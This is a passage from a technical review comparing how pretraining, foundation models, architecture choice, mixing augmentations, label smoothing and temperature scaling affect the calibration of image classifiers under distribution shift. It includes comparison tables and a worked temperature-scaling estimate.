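Minderer and colleagues argue that a user should normally take the more accurate network in such a pair. They simulated a user who rejects the least confident predictions, with a fixed penalty for each rejection and a larger one for each accepted mistake. Within each family, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty at rejection rates up to 70%. But this test is largely insensitive to calibration. If the user rejects a fixed share of the images, only the order of the confidences matters, so lowering every confidence by 10 points would not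 change the result. Calibration matters more to a user who accepts every prediction above 90% confidence and expects nine in ten of those near the threshold to be right.

### Pretraining

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) compared 40-layer wide residual networks trained from scratch with ones pretrained on downsampled ImageNet. For the Tiny-ImageNet comparison, they removed that dataset's 200 classes from the pretraining images. The values are calibration errors on clean test images, in per cent, without temperature scaling.

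| Metric and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS, from scratch | 6.4 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| RMS, pretrained | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Adaptive ECE, from scratch | 2.9 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Adaptive ECE, pretrained | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

These gains are larger than those from mixing on the same clean images. On CIFAR-100, a similar network had an RMS error of 4.4% even with PixMix and CutMix combined, compared with 3.6% with pretraining. The choice of pretraining images made little difference on CIFAR-10, where pretraining on photographs of places gave an RMS error of 3.1% instead of 2.9%.

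Some of the improvement may have come from the training schedule. The networks trained from scratch ran for 100 epochs with dropout, while the pretrained ones ran for 10 epochs on CIFAR (20 on Tiny-ImageNet) without dropout. A shorter run gives a network less time to become overconfident on its training images. Higher accuracy probably helped too. The paper doesn't list accuracy next to these calibration errors, but in its experiments with unequal class sizes, pretraining cut the error rate on the least imbalanced version of CIFAR-100 from 47.0% to 33.5%.

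Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether these pretrained networks were less confident on unrelated pictures, such as textures, scenes and noise, but didn't measure their calibration on corrupted or shifted images. With CIFAR-100, the chance that a random unrelated picture got a lower confidence than a random test image rose from 69.4% to 83.1% with pretraining. This is encouraging for shifted images, but it isn't a measure of calibration, because an unrelated picture has no correct class.

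Minderer and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They compared BiT networks pretrained on three datasets of very different sizes and found that the amount of pretraining had no consistent effect on calibration. The largest dataset, JFT-300, has about 300 million labelled images. The table gives adaptive ECE on clean ImageNet after temperature scaling, in per cent.

| Network | ImageNet (1.3 million images) | ImageNet-21k (about 13 million) | JFT-300 (300 million) |
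|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50 layers | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.85 |
| BiT, 101 layers, three times as wide | 2.72 | 3.11 | 2.36 |

However, temperature scaling had left little error for pretraining to remove. Each of the 100 bins held 400 predictions. If a bin has accuracy $a$ and is perfectly calibrated, chance alone produces an average absolute error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{400}},$$

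which is 1.2% at 90% accuracy and 2.0% at 50%. Much of the 1.8% measured for the smaller network could therefore be noise.

The two studies also used different baselines. Even the least pretrained BiT network had seen all 1.3 million ImageNet images, while the CIFAR networks trained from scratch had seen at most 50,000. In the mathematical model of Zhang and colleagues, overconfidence comes from estimating too much from too few examples. Pretraining leaves less to estimate from the target images, so it should help most when there are few of them. This would reconcile the two results, although neither study tested it.

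Minderer and colleagues also tested the number of pretraining images and the length of pretraining separately. The number of images had no significant effect on calibration. Longer pretraining lowered the larger network's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its calibration error from 1.9% to 2.8%. These measurements also used clean images, so more images or longer pretraining could still improve calibration under shift.

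### Foundation models under realistic shift

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest test of pretraining under shift. For each of eight tasks, they trained six architectures from scratch, including ResNet-50, ViT-Base and a small ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional design). They also fine-tuned four foundation models, large pretrained networks meant to be adapted to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, while DINOv2 and MAE learned from images alone. For the medical tasks, they added BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images.

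The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift regardless of which correction method was applied afterward. They also outperformed a strong baseline of networks trained from scratch and corrected with an energy-based method that used unrelated texture photographs. The difference was especially clear in the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, but it appeared in the ECE too. The paper presents these results as plots, so they can't be compared exactly with the mixing results.

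Because foundation models are often larger than the networks they replace, Roschewitz and colleagues varied model size separately, and they attribute the gain to pretraining. Architecture could still contribute, since the networks trained from scratch included several convolutional designs and the foundation models are mainly transformers. Some of the shifts may also have been smaller for the foundation models. CLIP's pretraining data probably included many drawings, so moving from photographs to sketches may have been less of a change for it than for a network trained only on the photographs. Drawings in the pretraining data can't explain a gain on mammograms from a different scanner, however.

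Temperature scaling with texture photographs still improved calibration under shift in networks that had been pretrained and then fine-tuned. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned networks, with each network's temperature fitted before averaging.

### Newer networks that start out underconfident

On clean ImageNet images, Hekler and colleagues found that their ConvNeXt was more accurate than their ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 9.4% against 3.8%. They present this as contradicting the earlier finding that newer networks are better calibrated. Most of the conflict disappears after temperature scaling, which reduces the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for ViT. ConvNeXt's miscalibration came almost entirely from confidence that was too low on average, which temperature scaling could correct with a single parameter.

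This low confidence helped on new photographs. From clean ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the three newer networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the three older ones (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin, another vision transformer). On ImageNet-A, ECE hardly changed for the newer networks but rose sharply for the older ones. The invented model with lower confidence showed the same pattern.

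Temperature scaling can then worsen calibration under shift. It raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at corruption severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5, and worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A. Even after temperature scaling, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones on both sets, so lower confidence doesn't explain their whole advantage.

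Pretraining alone doesn't explain the low confidence either. All three newer networks had trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, before their final training. The ViT had trained on the nearly identical ImageNet-21k but was not underconfident. BEiT and EVA had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, but ConvNeXt was underconfident without this step.

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four kinds of medical image: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. This conflicts with the ImageNet results of Minderer and colleagues, so an architecture's advantage may depend on the kind of image and the amount of training data.

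When they corrupted the skin photographs, calibration error rose with classification error for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The unusual behaviour seen on ImageNet disappeared. They conclude that it came from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar images, and not from the architecture. Softened labels in the original training could also have caused it, in which case fine-tuning with ordinary labels would have removed the low confidence. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the corrupted skin photographs, well below that of ResNet.

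### The changes side by side

The table lists the closest comparisons. Each row changes one part of a network, or two in one case, and shows the error in per cent before and after the change, separated by an arrow. Empty cells mean that no like-for-like figure is available.

| Change | Test set | Metric | No temperature fitted | Temperature fitted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixing** | | | | | |
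| Mixup, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-V2 | adaptive ECE | 9.6 → 6.5 | 4.1 → 4.3 | Pinto |
| Mixup, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Sketch | adaptive ECE | 22.9 → 18.3 | 14.5 → 15.3 | Pinto |
| Mixup, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | RMS | 12.0 → 7.3 | | PixMix paper |
| CutMix, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | RMS | 12.0 → 9.1 | | PixMix paper |
| PixMix, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | RMS | 12.0 → 6.3 | | PixMix paper |
| AugMix, wide residual network | CIFAR-10-C | adaptive ECE | 15.9 → 5.8 | 12.6 → 4.6 | Pinto |
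| **Architecture** | | | | | |
| VGG-16 to wide residual network | CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 | ECE | 33.2 → 28.8 | 18.5 → 22.5 | Ziomek and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 to ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ECE | 4.0 → 2.8 | 18.3 → 10.1 | Ziomek and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 to ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, clean | adaptive ECE | 3.8 → 9.4 | 2.1 → 1.6 | Hekler and colleagues |
| BiT to ViT | ImageNet-C | adaptive ECE | | | Minderer and colleagues |
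| **Pretraining** | | | | | |
| None to small-image ImageNet | CIFAR-100, clean | RMS | 13.3 → 3.6 | | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ImageNet to JFT-300, 50-layer BiT | ImageNet, clean | adaptive ECE | | 1.85 → 1.85 | Minderer and colleagues |
| None to foundation model | eight shifted tasks | ECE | | | Roschewitz and colleagues |
| **Architecture and pretraining** | | | | | |
| ResNet-18 to pretrained ViT-B | CIFAR-10, 19 corruptions | ECE | 16.3 → 7.2 | | Gong |
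| **Mixing on a pretrained network** | | | | | |
| CutMix, ViT-B | CIFAR-10, 19 corruptions | ECE | 7.2 → 3.2 | | Gong |

Temperature scaling can reverse a comparison between architectures, as it does some comparisons between mixing methods. On severely corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the wide residual network was better calibrated than VGG-16 before scaling and worse afterwards. On ImageNet-C, the transformer's lead over the ResNet-152 grew from 1.2 to 8.2 points with scaling. The ImageNet-C comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, though, since the two networks may have had different training recipes, and both were probably underconfident before scaling.

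Gong's thesis is the only source in the table that measured both mixing and a change of network with the same metric on the same corrupted images. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a ViT-B, almost certainly pretrained, cut the ECE from 16.3% to 7.2%. Adding CutMix to the ResNet-18 instead cut it to 8.2%, so the two changes look almost equally effective.

The confidence of the ResNet-18 with CutMix and the ViT-B without mixing was about equally trustworthy, but on the corrupted images the ResNet-18 was right 66.9% of the time and the ViT-B 89.1%. A clinic that sent every doubtful image to a physician would therefore have to send many more with the ResNet-18. This ResNet-18 was unusually weak, so a better-trained one would probably narrow the gap.

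### Mixing inside the architecture

Comparisons of architectures usually compare finished networks, each trained with its own recipe. Torchvision's recipe for ViT-B/16 includes Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. The recipes generally associated with DeiT (a vision transformer designed to train on ImageNet alone), Swin and ConvNeXt also combine Mixup and CutMix. However, readers can't tell from an architecture's name how a particular network was trained. Hekler and colleagues cite CutMix among the techniques that newer models use and describe each network's pretraining, but they don't say which of their six networks were trained with mixing.

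Comparing architectures without augmentation is difficult partly for practical reasons. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found that every combination of augmentation and regularization they tried improved the accuracy of a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. A ViT trained on ImageNet without augmentation would be a cleaner comparison with a plain ResNet, but few people would want to use it.

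Training with softened labels can produce a recognizable pattern in which a network is underconfident on clean images and better calibrated on corrupted ones. ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT show this pattern. Minderer and colleagues found it in only one of the model families they compared, the convolutional EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was also the only one trained with label smoothing.

They tested the explanation by training EfficientNet-B4 networks on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, a network trained with some smoothing always had the lowest ECE on ImageNet-C, and the best amount depended on the corruption's severity. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every severity. Residual networks behaved similarly. Label smoothing had therefore improved calibration under corruption only by lowering confidence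 overall.

Mixup's split labels act partly like label smoothing. If mixing helps a modern architecture mainly by lowering its confidence, temperature scaling should remove most of the benefit. The advantage of ViT and MLP-Mixer survived scaling, so softened labels probably don't explain it. Mixing could still have contributed by raising accuracy, which temperature scaling doesn't undo.

Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling barely improved Swin's calibration, even on clean images, and they suspect that something in its design is responsible. The cause might instead be Swin's usual training recipe, which includes mixing, because Wang and colleagues had found that residual networks trained with Mixup were also harder to correct with a single temperature. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training Swin both with and without mixing.

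### Does mixing still help a pretrained network?

In Gong's experiments with a fine-tuned ViT-B, Mixup and CutMix both clearly lowered ECE on corrupted images, and CutMix did so without worsening calibration on clean ones.

Accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.2 points with Mixup and 1.3 with CutMix. If the network was overconfident, lower confidence must account for more than half of each improvement. Temperature scaling might have achieved much of this without any mixing. As a rough check, suppose there are two classes and the ViT-B has the same confidence on every image in a set. Its confidence would be 99.1% on clean images, where its accuracy is 97.8%, and 96.3% on corrupted ones, where its accuracy is 89.1%. The temperature that corrects the clean images is then

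$$T = \frac{\log(0.991/0.009)}{\log(0.978/0.022)} \approx 1.24.$$

Dividing the logits by 1.24 lowers the confidence on corrupted images to about 93.3%. The remaining gap of 4.2 points is slightly smaller than Mixup's 4.5% and a point larger than CutMix's 3.2%. Real confidences vary from image to image, so the calculation shows only that a large part of the gain could disappear.

The PixMix paper's ImageNet experiments also started from a trained network, a ResNet-50, and mixing clearly reduced its calibration error on ImageNet-C. But that network had already trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the result is weak evidence about networks pretrained on a much larger dataset.

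Steiner and colleagues varied mixing and pretraining separately but mainly measured accuracy. They trained vision transformers of several sizes on ImageNet or ImageNet-21k, with 28 combinations of augmentation and regularization. The augmentation settings combined Mixup, with $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.8, and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image operations.

On ImageNet, the right augmentation and regularization raised accuracy about as much as ten times more training images would have. On ImageNet-21k, with the same computing budget, they lowered accuracy for all but the largest networks. With ten times that budget, they helped more networks but still lowered accuracy for the smaller ones. Mixing and extra data are therefore partly substitutes for improving accuracy. If calibration under shift follows accuracy, as it did across the networks Minderer and colleagues studied, mixing should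 also improve calibration less after extensive pretraining.

Steiner and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained transformers on about 3,000 photographs of pets and on about 30,000 satellite images. Extra augmentation and regularization during fine-tuning did not improve accuracy, so any calibration gain from mixing would have to come from lower confidence, which a fitted temperature can also provide.

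The more than 50,000 networks they released allow a more direct test of Mixup. Two pairs of augmentation settings differ only in Mixup's $\alpha$ (0.2 versus 0.5, and 0.5 versus 0.8). The larger of the two label weights in a mixed image averages 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.2$, 0.82 at 0.5 and 0.77 at 0.8. No pair compares training with and without Mixup at the same RandAugment setting, so these networks can be used to measure the effect of stronger mixing but not the effect of mixing itself.

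For foundation models, the nearest evidence again comes from other ways of lowering confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned foundation models with label smoothing and a term that rewards spread-out predictions. Before any correction of the networks' confidence, this combination gave the best calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks, but it often worsened calibration on clean images. It was best on seven tasks for networks trained from scratch, so pretraining did not remove the benefit of lower confidence. They conclude that neither kind of network needs such training if the user corrects its confidence afterwards.

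Many users keep a foundation model's features fixed and train only a final layer, so mixing can change much less. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* compares training losses for this layer across 15 combinations of dataset and model. With DINOv2, no loss reliably improved much on temperature scaling. With CLIP, the gains that appeared came from directly penalizing the difference between confidence and accuracy. Split labels don't do this, because they lower the target confidence by the same amount whether or not the network is overconfident.
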